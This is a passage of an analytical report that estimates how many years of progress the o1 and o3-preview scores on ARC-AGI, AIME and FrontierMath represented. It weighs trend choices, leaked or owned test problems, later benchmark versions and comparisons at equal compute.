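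The trend in the best systems gives similar estimates in raw points and log-odds, because it ran through the middle of the range, where the two scales nearly agree. Starting from 20% in 2020, log-odds give jumps of about 2.4 and 4.7 years. Using this trend also fits AI Impacts' usual practice of following the best performance at a task even when a new kind of machine takes over, as aircraft did from steamships on the Atlantic. The best-supported estimate is that o3-preview was a few years ahead of earlier AI on these puzzles.

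The GPT-only trend is useful for a narrower purpose, judging how much the jump should have surprised someone who expected language models to keep improving as they had since 2020. That person should have been very surprised, but a few scores near zero are too weak a trend to estimate how many decades of progress the jump represented, or to count it as a robust discontinuity.

### Where "11 years of progress" came from

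The day after the announcement, the daily newsletter AI News gave a different number in its headline, *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces, makes 11 years of progress in ARC-AGI* (2024). It reported that o1 had reached 32% in its highest setting and that o3 then reached 87.5%, "about 11 years worth of progress on the GPT3->4o scaling curve". The newsletter does not show how it calculated the 11 years.

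The most likely calculation is

$$\frac{87.5 - 32}{5} = 11.1$$

This calculation divides the gain over o1 by the five points that separate GPT-3 from GPT-4o. Those five points took four years, so the result is 11.1 four-year steps, or about 44 years. If the newsletter got its number this way, the headline is too low by a factor of four under its own method.

Even the corrected figure mixes two trends, because it starts from o1's score but uses the rate of progress from before o1. Under AI Impacts' rules, the result is about 8 years if the calculation starts from o1 and includes it in the rate, or about 65 years if it leaves o1 out and starts from GPT-4o.

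Calculating the GPT-only trend in log-odds, with GPT-3's score of zero replaced by 1%, is defensible and happens to give 11 years. Replacing the zero with 0.5% would have given 8 years. The newsletter mentions neither log-odds nor a replacement for zero, and its headline figure, though plausible, has no sound derivation.

### Chollet's case for a step change

In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet argues that o3-preview worked differently from the GPT models, and he treats its score as evidence of this. His argument does not depend on a count of years.

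In his account, an ordinary language model stores millions of small "programs" absorbed from human writing, and it responds to a prompt by fetching and applying the one that fits. This can produce great skill at familiar tasks, but a new kind of task requires assembling a new program from known parts. The older models could not do this while answering, and ARC-AGI tests whether a model can. Four years of larger models and more data had moved the score from 0% to 5%, far below what brute-force search could do. He wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

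Chollet proposed that o3 fills this gap by searching through many chains of thought, each describing in words how to solve the puzzle, with some kind of evaluator guiding it towards good ones. He said this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 works.

Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle. ARC Prize puts his score at 43%, against 5% for GPT-4o answering directly. That fits Chollet's view that search was the missing ingredient. But it weakens another part of this account, because it also means that a model of the GPT-4 generation could gain much from more computing if someone built the search around it. By contrast, o3-preview did this kind of work in its own chain of thought, without a program to check the candidates, and did it much better.

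Lambert disputes that o3 contains a search procedure. In Interconnects, he argues that the simplest explanation is that o3 scales up o1's architecture and training method, generates many samples, and chooses the answer by vote. The token counts fit this, since about 56,000 tokens per sample is a believable length for a single chain of thought. DeepSeek later produced long, self-correcting chains of thought using a simple training loop without search, which makes Lambert's explanation more plausible.

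If Lambert is right, the change in method came with o1, and o3-preview scaled it up. But in September, ARC Prize judged that o1 was "not a departure from the broader paradigm of fitting a curve" and that AI still needed new ideas. By December, Chollet credited the whole o series with fixing the central weakness of language models. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI changed something important between the two models or whether the first judgment was too harsh because it rested on o1-preview's modest score.

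Lambert also called o3 a "step change", so the two men disagree more about how o3 works than about how important it is. A new mechanism doesn't necessarily represent many years of progress, since a new method may be only slightly ahead of the old ones. Large gains can also come without o1's mechanism, as in 2024, when the Kaggle record rose by 22.5 points through methods unrelated to o1.

Another objection is that, as *Thoughts on OpenAI o3* (2024) argues, scores on a test of a single skill can leap from near 0% to near 100% in a short time. ARC-AGI-1 is closer to a single-skill test than most, since every task has the same format and requires inferring a rule from a few examples. In the S-shaped model described earlier, such a test has a high α, so a modest gain in capability moves an AI system's score through most of its range. On a test that mixes easy and very hard questions, the same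 rise in score would take longer.

### Training on the puzzles

ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3-preview that wasn't trained on the public puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how many of the model's 75.7 points came from that training.

Each point that came from the training takes 0.8 years off the jump on the GPT-only trend and about 0.14 years off the jump on the trend that includes o1. If the training added 20 points, a guess chosen only for illustration, the 56-year jump would fall to 40 years and the 6-year jump to a little over 3.

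Training on ARC puzzles may not explain most of the result. The semi-private puzzles are harder than the training ones, and each follows its own rule, so a model cannot pass by remembering answers. Practice can still help a great deal with the format and the kinds of rules that puzzle designers like. The released o3, which lacked this training, scored lower, but it also used less computing power per puzzle, so the difference does not show how much the training helped.

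The objection is strongest against comparisons with GPT-4o and o1, which did not have this preparation. It is much weaker against the comparison with Kaggle entries, because contestants could train on the same public puzzles and built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI. This is another reason to prefer the trend in the best systems.

### ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and the reset of the trend

After o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1 could no longer show a large jump. The average rate since GPT-3 had risen to about 19 points a year, so the remaining 12.5 points equalled about eight months of progress at that rate. ARC Prize already described the test as close to saturated, and in March 2025 it moved its competition to a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would still score over 95%.

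The best entry in the first ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24% on the private set, at a cost of $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. These systems ran offline on limited hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model and four modest graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training.

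The same measure gives a much smaller result for ARC-AGI-2. If the record was near zero at launch, it rose by about 40 points a year during the 2025 competition, so the gain from 24% to 91.25% represents 1.7 years of progress. That gain took about 13 months, so the jump is about seven months. On ARC-AGI-1, a gain of nearly the same number of points over GPT-4o represented 56 years. The difference comes almost entirely from how fast scores rose before each gain, which was a point every nine days on ARC-AGI-2 and a point every ten months on ARC-AGI-1.

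ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Leading models scored below 1% at launch. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model on the standard setup and called this another "step-function change". Faisal reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%.

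The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tests models with a "provider adapter", which keeps their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With this adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6. A trend line that switched between the two setups would show a jump of 30 points or more even if the model stayed the same.

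A new version also changes which methods look strong. Brute-force search could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a search program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public set. This lower score does not mean that program search has got worse since 2020, just as the fall from 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 to 24% on ARC-AGI-2 does not mean that AI has declined. Scores from different versions cannot be plotted as one trend without a way to convert between them.

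ARC Prize designs each version of ARC-AGI around what current systems cannot do, so scores start near zero. If they stay there for a few years, the first system to do well will appear to be decades ahead of the trend. If they rise soon after launch, as they did on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, an equally large gain will put a system only a short time ahead of the trend. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas, in early 2027.

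## AIME and FrontierMath: large gains on short records

The two mathematics tests barely have an earlier trend to compare against, while ARC-AGI-1 has several. Students took the 2024 AIME about seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and Epoch AI published FrontierMath only six weeks before OpenAI announced o3-preview's score on it. A few older models' AIME scores allow a rough estimate of the gains in years of progress, but FrontierMath had no usable record of earlier scores.

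### The scores on AIME 2024

OpenAI reported single-sample scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1, which it ran at its highest computing setting. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives almost the same score for o1, 74.6%. The scores reported for GPT-4o vary more. The 9.3% comes from a table in OpenAI's announcement, but the announcement's text gives 12%, and LangDB's *Benchmarks Comparison*, a vendor's table that doesn't say who ran the tests, gives 15.0%.

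In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3-preview scored 96.7% on AIME, or 29 of the 30 problems. This is probably a majority-vote score, because OpenAI's chart showed it next to 83.3% for o1, which is o1's majority vote of 64 in the September table. For the released o3, the website There's An AI For That lists 91.6% and LangDB lists 90.3%. These figures are safer to compare with o1's 74.4%.

### Building an earlier trend

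The 2024 exam did not exist when OpenAI built GPT-3, and a trend that goes back to 2020 has to assume a score for it. Zero is a reasonable assumption, because a random guess is right only once in a thousand tries. If GPT-3 would have scored 0%, OpenAI's models gained 9.3 points in four years, or 2.3 a year. The discontinuity size for o1 is then

$$\frac{74.4 - 9.3}{2.3} - 0.3 \approx 28 \text{ years}$$

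The next point in the record is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba, reports that it solved 1 of 30 problems. If the trend starts there instead of at GPT-3's assumed score, the rate rises to about 11.5 points a year and the jump shrinks from 28 years of progress to about 5.

The result also depends on which model ends the earlier trend. *AceMath* (2024) reports a score of 5 out of 30 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary language model from July 2024. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had specialised for mathematics scored 7 out of 30 in May 2024. The table shows o1's jump for each choice of starting and ending point. The log-odds calculations replace GPT-3's score of zero with 0.1%, the rate for random guessing.

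| Last result before o1 | From GPT-3, raw points | From GPT-4 Turbo, raw points | From GPT-3, log-odds | From GPT-4 Turbo, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 9.3% | 28 years | 5.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16.7% | 14 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Specialised Gemini, 23.3% | 8.4 years | 1.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |

Dropping the first point cuts the raw-point figures by a factor of five to eight. Only two of the twelve estimates reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and both depend on an assumed score for a model that nobody could have tested at the time. The top left figure in log-odds would still be only about 5 years if GPT-3's score of zero were replaced with 1% instead of 0.1%.

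The shorter trend is also weak because GPT-4 Turbo answered only one of 30 questions correctly. With two correct answers, the 5-year jump would have been about 12 years, and with none it would have been about 3. By the method for small tests described earlier, one correct answer in 30 is consistent with a true rate from 0.8% to 17%. That range includes GPT-4o's 9.3%, so the two scores do not establish that GPT-4o was better.

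The date is uncertain too. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and a finished version in April 2024, but Alibaba's table lists only "GPT-4 Turbo". If the score belongs to the April version, the two results are five weeks apart and o1's jump shrinks to about eight months.

Later scores give a rough check. In LangDB's table, which uses the label "AIME" without a year, GPT-4o scores 15.0% and GPT-4.1, an ordinary model that OpenAI released in April 2025, scores 43.7%. At that rate of about 31 points a year, ordinary models would have needed a further year and a half to match o1's score in the same table, 72.3%. The check may understate the jump, because by 2025 developers could train ordinary models on text that reasoning models had written, and the 2024 problems had been online for more than a year.

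The evidence best supports putting o1 between one and five years ahead of earlier general-purpose models. The 28-year figure reflects how slowly scores had risen since 2020, but it relies on the assumption that the first few points on the exam are no harder to gain than points in the middle. None of these trends is well enough established to make o1 a robust discontinuity.

Specialised systems narrow the gap further. In the month o1 was announced, Alibaba reported that a small model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 19 of the 30 problems when it could run Python code and a second model picked the best of 256 attempts. That 63% is not far below o1's single-sample score, but it is fairer to compare it with the 93% that o1 reached when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 of its samples. o1 did not run code in either case.

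### Leaked problems

If o1's training data included some of the 2024 AIME problems from the web, part of its gain would come from memorization. GPT-4 Turbo's preview version did not have this advantage, because it was released before the exam.

Students sat the 2025 exam in February 2025, after OpenAI had finished o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and after DeepSeek had released R1. Comparing the two years is therefore a test for leaks. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* has single-sample scores for both:

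| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.6% | 71.4% | −3.2 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 88.0% | 82.5% | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 70.4% | −8.3 |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 54.8% | −8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 69.3% | 51.5% | −17.8 |

Every model did worse on the new exam. They may have seen some of the old problems, or the new ones may have been harder, and the scores alone don't show which. The score for o1 fell by 3.2 points, about half the 6.5-point standard deviation between runs on the 2024 exam. Even if leaked problems caused the whole drop, subtracting it would shorten the 28-year estimate by about 1.4 years and the 5-year estimate by about three months.

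The nearly 18-point fall of the distilled model, an older Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning, is more suspicious. Leaks are thus a serious concern for some models that came after o1, but they do not explain much of o1's own lead.

A second check comes from the OTIS Mock AIME, an unofficial exam that students in an American olympiad training programme write each year. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes a test set of 45 of these problems, 30 of them from the 2025 edition. According to OTIS, that edition opened on December 19, 2024, three months after OpenAI announced o1's scores and a day before it announced o3-preview's. The organisers say the mock exam is perhaps two to four problems harder than the real one.

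On this set, Epoch AI found that ordinary models "seem to be making fairly slow progress" and that reasoning models score well above them. This is harder to reconcile with the quick rise from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 in LangDB's table. One possible explanation is that ordinary models improved on the official exam partly because its problems had leaked. If so, their progress on new problems was slower, and o1 was more than a year and a half ahead of them.

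### How little room was left above o1

o1 had already used up most of the scale. If the trend runs from GPT-3 to o1, the rate is about 17 points a year, and the 25.6 points that remained were worth a year and a half of progress. A perfect score in December 2024 would have been a jump of 1.2 years. o3-preview's 96.7%, taken at face value, was a jump of about one year, and the released o3's 91.6% four months later was a jump of about five months.

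If the trend starts at GPT-4 Turbo, AIME scores rose about 84 points a year up to o1. o3-preview was exactly on that trend. Even a perfect score would have put it only about two weeks ahead, so AIME scores had room to show a large improvement for o1 but almost no room to show one for o3.

### FrontierMath had no earlier trend

When Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3-preview had scored 25.2%.

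The method cannot convert the 23-point gain in six weeks into years of progress, because it needs an earlier rate of improvement to divide by. All the earlier scores came from one round of tests of models that were then current, so they don't provide one. Six weeks is only how long the test had existed, so it cannot be used to estimate how fast models had been improving at this kind of mathematics.

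An analyst could instead date each score by the model's release and test older models to extend the record backward. Suppose a model from 2020 would have scored 0%. If the best model before o3-preview had a true success rate of 2%, scores had risen half a percentage point a year, and o3-preview's jump equals about 46 years of progress at that pace. If the true rate was 1%, a difference of three correct answers on a set of 300 problems, the jump equals about 97 years. In log-odds, with 0.1% in place of zero, the two figures are about 3 and 6 years.

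Testing older models would fix some of this. Epoch AI could run every model on the same corrected problems, repeat each run many times to measure success rates near 1%, and estimate when models first solved any of them. Leaked problems would not be a concern for models that predate the test.

The retest would leave other gaps. GPT-3 could read and write only about 2,000 tokens at once, so it could not use Epoch AI's current limit of a million. Developers have withdrawn many older models, and outsiders cannot run o3-preview on the corrected problems. If all the models from 2020 to 2023 scored zero, the results would show that they were below the test's range but not how quickly they were approaching it.

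### What the 25.2% measured

OpenAI's chart had two bars for o3-preview, a darker one at about 7% and a lighter one at 25.2%. OpenAI did not explain the difference. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, who refers to Epoch AI's evaluation as "our own", says that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. The commenter says the higher scores could reflect "some combination of extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding, majority vote, etc." Scaffolding is the software around a model that runs its code, manages its attempts and feeds results back to it.

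The same commenter had seen o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes and backtrack in an internal dialogue. This suggests that longer reasoning accounts for some of the gap between the two bars, at least for o3-mini. OpenAI's spending per problem on o3-preview's run is unknown.

On the invented trend of half a point a year, the jump is about 46 years using the 25.2% bar and about 10 years using the 7% bar. The darker bar is the more natural comparison with the 2% that earlier models scored in ordinary runs, although OpenAI has not confirmed that it shows a single attempt.

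The problems also vary widely in difficulty. At the time, about a quarter were in Tier 1, half in Tier 2 and a quarter in Tier 3. Tier 1 problems resemble olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, and a model could have scored 25% by solving all of them and nothing else. o3-preview's correct answers may not all have come from Tier 1, but the score does not demonstrate research-level ability.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that some problems turned out to need fewer ideas than their authors expected. It considers a hypothetical later model that scores 60%. That model might be only slightly better at school-level proofs, or, if earlier models had already solved most of the unexpectedly simple problems, it might have begun to reason like a researcher. Readers who cannot see the problems cannot tell which. Converting score gains into years of progress has the same limitation,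 since it assumes that equal gains represent similar amounts of progress.

### Epoch AI's retest

Epoch AI tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and published the result on April 18, 2025, two days after the model came out. o3 scored about 10%, which TechRepublic reported was well below the score OpenAI had announced in December (Crouse, 2025). o3-mini, at its high setting, had earlier scored 11% in Epoch AI's test.

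The retest does not show that the 25.2% was false. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more compute, and it ran the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. The model had also changed, since the released o3 could not use as much compute per question as o3-preview.

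The 10% score is the better measure of how far publicly available AI had advanced by spring 2025, because it shows what customers got. It is roughly level with the darker bar, and on the invented trend it represents a jump of about 15 years instead of 46. The 25.2% is better evidence of what OpenAI could do privately with an unknown amount of computing.

Errors in the answer key could have made both o3-preview's 25.2% and the earlier 2% lower than the true success rates. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrections in June covered even more. If a third of the problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. In one of the public problems, the author had made a mistake in the statement, so the key didn't match the right answer to the problem as written,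 which several models had found.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI's ownership of most of the problems became public in stages. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before FrontierMath's launch in November 2024 and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, and said that its agreement with OpenAI had allowed it to tell them this.

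In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu confirms that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them. That agreement is weak protection, and it does not cover less direct uses, such as choosing between training methods by their scores on the test. The holdout set was not ready to check the December result, because Epoch AI was still finalising the set when it published its statement about access.

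Later results give some indirect evidence about whether OpenAI's access to solutions inflated its FrontierMath scores. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 withheld problems. The model thus solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked and 11% of the ones it had. If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

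Eight solved problems are too few for a precise comparison, and GPT-5 Pro is a different model from o3-preview. The evidence makes it less likely that OpenAI routinely trains its models on the answers, but it doesn't show what happened before December 2024. The undisclosed setup is still the bigger obstacle to interpreting o3-preview's 25.2%.

### Both tests by late 2026

AIME no longer separates leading models. The website There's An AI For That lists both Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5.2 Thinking at 100% on the 2025 exam. Scores on the mock exam were also nearing the maximum by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 87.2% at its medium setting, according to AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025).

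FrontierMath took longer, but models have now solved nearly all of its hardest tier.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at launch | about 2% | – | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 25.2% | – | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | Released o3 | about 10% | – | Epoch AI |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | – | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – | 2% | Epoch AI |
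| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% (corrected set) | OpenAI |

The last score, 97.6%, comes from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones. Later that month, a Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), said the model had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it also holds the record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics tests.

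OpenAI's access to solutions cannot explain this rise. Anthropic has no such access, yet its Claude models also solved most of the tier. GPT-6 Astra must have solved nearly all the remaining problems whose solutions Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI.

Two years of later results suggest that o3-preview's FrontierMath score was months ahead of the trend. In Epoch AI's tests, Google's models rose from 10% in June 2025 to 38% in November. A straight line between those scores passes o3-preview's 25.2% in early September, a little over eight months after OpenAI's announcement. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold in November, which may explain some of the rise.

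AIME shows a similar lag. GPT-5 reached 95.7% in LangDB's table in August 2025, almost eight months after OpenAI announced 96.7% for o3-preview. This comparison is weaker because the two scores differ by less than one problem and o3-preview's score probably came from a majority vote. Still, both lags are what one would expect if OpenAI had used a great deal of computing in December 2024 to get results that ordinary use of public models would soon match.

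From June to November 2025, FrontierMath scores rose at about 61 points a year. At that rate, the 23-point gain from 2% to 25.2% equals four and a half months of progress. This rate cannot replace a trend from before the gain, because reasoning models had by then sped up progress, and a jump that starts a faster trend will always look small against it. But it does rule out the possibility that o3-preview's December score was an outlier that models would take years to match.

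Epoch AI has since started another benchmark with first scores near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduces a test of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Five systems were tested, each with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. These scores are as close to zero as FrontierMath's were in November 2024, but later models can be tested under the same conditions because all five systems worked alone with the same published software and budget.

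## What remains of the jump when computing per task is held fixed

o1 wrote far more than GPT-4o before answering, so some of its lead may have come from extra computing. Comparing the two models on an equal budget should show how much, but there are two ways to make the budgets equal:

- Raise the old model's budget to match the new one's. On AIME, this leaves nearly all of o1's lead in place.
- Cut the new model's budget to match the old one's. On similar tests, this removes most of the gain.

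Let old(*c*) and new(*c*) be the two models' scores with computing *c* per problem. If *S* is the small budget of an ordinary answer and *L* is the larger budget of a reasoning model, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reported gain} &= \text{new}(L) - \text{old}(S)\\
\text{gain at the large budget} &= \text{new}(L) - \text{old}(L)\\
\text{gain at the small budget} &= \text{new}(S) - \text{old}(S)
\end{aligned}
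$$

The large-budget comparison shows whether anyone could have gotten o1's results earlier by using more computing with GPT-4o. How much answers improved for the same amount of computing is clear from the small-budget comparison.

### GPT-4o with 64 votes

The simplest way to use more computing per task with an ordinary model is to sample many answers and take a majority vote. OpenAI published majority-vote scores over 64 samples for AIME 2024 next to the single-sample scores.

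| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 64 | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 points |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 points |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 points |

GPT-4o solved about four of the 30 AIME problems when its 64 answers to each were put to a vote, and o1 solved about 22 with a single answer. Voting closed 4.1 percentage points of the 65-point gap between the two models' single-answer scores.

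GPT-4o's small gain from voting partly reflects its score being near the bottom of the scale. In log-odds, voting helped GPT-4o almost as much as o1, raising their scores by 0.41 and 0.54. But with single answers, GPT-4o trails o1 by 3.3 in log-odds, so voting closed only about an eighth of that gap.

OpenAI did not publish token counts, so comparing the computing used for 64 votes with that used for one o1 answer requires estimates from other models. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports that reasoning models used 9.5 times as many tokens as ordinary ones on AIME 2025. At that ratio, 64 ordinary answers contain as many tokens as nearly seven reasoning answers. *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025) gives an example from AIME 2024 in which an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters used 822 tokens. If GPT-4o used about as many per answer, its 64 answers came to roughly 53,000 tokens per problem.

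OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum setting, which may have used more than 9.5 times as many tokens as a single GPT-4o answer. It would have needed about 64 times as many to match the total for GPT-4o's votes. Token counts also only approximate computing, because a larger model uses more computing per token and OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size. Still, GPT-4o probably didn't use much less computing than o1, and it may have used more.

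Majority voting is only one way to spend the budget. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model*, tried several others with GPT-4o on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o picks the best of its own 4 answers | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o picks the best of its own 8 answers | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o criticises and revises its answer | 9.2% |
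| A mathematics agent built on GPT-4o | 15.6% |
| o1-preview, one answer | 44.0% |
| o1-mini, one answer | 62.0% |

Eight ordinary answers use about as many tokens as one reasoning answer, if the 9.5-fold ratio applies here. With eight answers, GPT-4o solved 12 problems instead of 11. The agent, which breaks a problem into smaller steps using instructions written for mathematics, solved 14. None of these methods came close to o1-preview's score.

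### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Spending more on repeated samples helps only if one of them is right and the system can tell which one. Researchers measure the first condition with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is right. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its samples, the chance of at least one right answer is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

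A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 64 samples. But on average only 1.3 of the 64 samples are right, so any wrong answer that comes up two or three times is likely to win a majority vote. The model would score well on pass@64 and still get the problem wrong in use.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the choice between samples matters. They had GPT-4o produce four answers to each question on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Accuracy stayed under 15% when AI models chose between the answers, but rose to 33% when a person chose. The models had failed to pick many of the right answers that GPT-4o produced.

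On ARC-AGI, a system can check a proposed rule by testing whether it reproduces the example grids. Greenblatt's program search used this check to bring GPT-4o to 43%. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (ARC Prize, 2025) gives o1's best score on the same benchmark as 35%. GPT-4o therefore did better than o1 alone when it had a large enough budget and software built for the puzzles. This method does not carry over to AIME, whose problems come with no examples to check against.

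Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, asked how far ordinary models could get with a perfect checker, which always picks a right answer if there is one. They ran four ordinary and five reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. They compared the best reasoning model's average score for a single answer with the weakest model's score for the best of five answers.

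The reasoning model led by only 3.5 points on the science test GPQA Diamond, but a large gap remained on AIME. In further experiments with up to 50 times as many calls, ordinary models approached the reasoning models on some tasks but gained less on the hardest ones.

The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing often succeeds on a multiple-choice test when a perfect checker picks from several tries. With four options per question, five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. On AIME, where a guess is right once in a thousand, five guesses would include it 0.5% of the time. The AIME result is therefore better evidence about mathematical ability, and it favours the reasoning models.

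Reasoning models do not always outperform ordinary ones when both use the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) uses pass@k at equal token budgets to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with an ordinary counterpart. The two kinds of model scored about the same on MATH-500, a set of competition problems easier than AIME. The reasoning models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. The wider gap on the newer exam could mean that ordinary models had benefited more from leaked problems, although people found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one.

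*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tests one reasoning model with and without its long chain of thought. With about 3,500 tokens per problem, the long chain gives the better single answer. If the model can submit two or more attempts, several short answers do better than one long chain that uses the same total number of tokens. Even without the long chain, the model does far better on AIME than an ordinary Qwen model, so its training improved its short answers too.

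These results bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it reliable on problems it could already solve in a few samples out of many. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes evidence on both sides. In one experiment, trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the models they started from solved more problems when given many samples. In another, training sometimes produced correct answers that the starting model had never found.

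*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason for the limit. If a model never solves a problem during training, it gets no reward to learn from, as happens in DeepSeek's training loop when all 16 responses fail. Training can also make a model's samples more alike and so eliminate rare solutions. The paper argues that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model past this limit.

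Outsiders cannot run these tests on o1, because OpenAI has not released the model it started from. The results would help predict how far the method can go, but they would barely change the size of o1's jump. AIME measures whether a system gives the right answer, so GPT-4o fails a problem if it solves it once in 50 tries and nobody can recognise the correct solution. Making such correct answers common is a real gain, even if the starting model already had the knowledge.

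### Limiting a reasoning model to a short answer

The small-budget comparison requires a reasoning model that can answer at several lengths and the ordinary model it came from. OpenAI has not released such a pair. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest public substitute, since users can set how long it reasons or turn extended reasoning off.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used this model in October 2025 to divide the gain from reasoning into two parts. He took the scores and token counts from Epoch AI's test runs and worked as follows:

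1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the tokens it wrote, and draw a straight line through them.
2. Add the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes is the model that Anthropic started from.
3. Measure how far that older model falls below the line. The distance is the gain from training when answers stay the same length.
4. Follow the line from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score. The rise is the gain from longer answers.

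| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |

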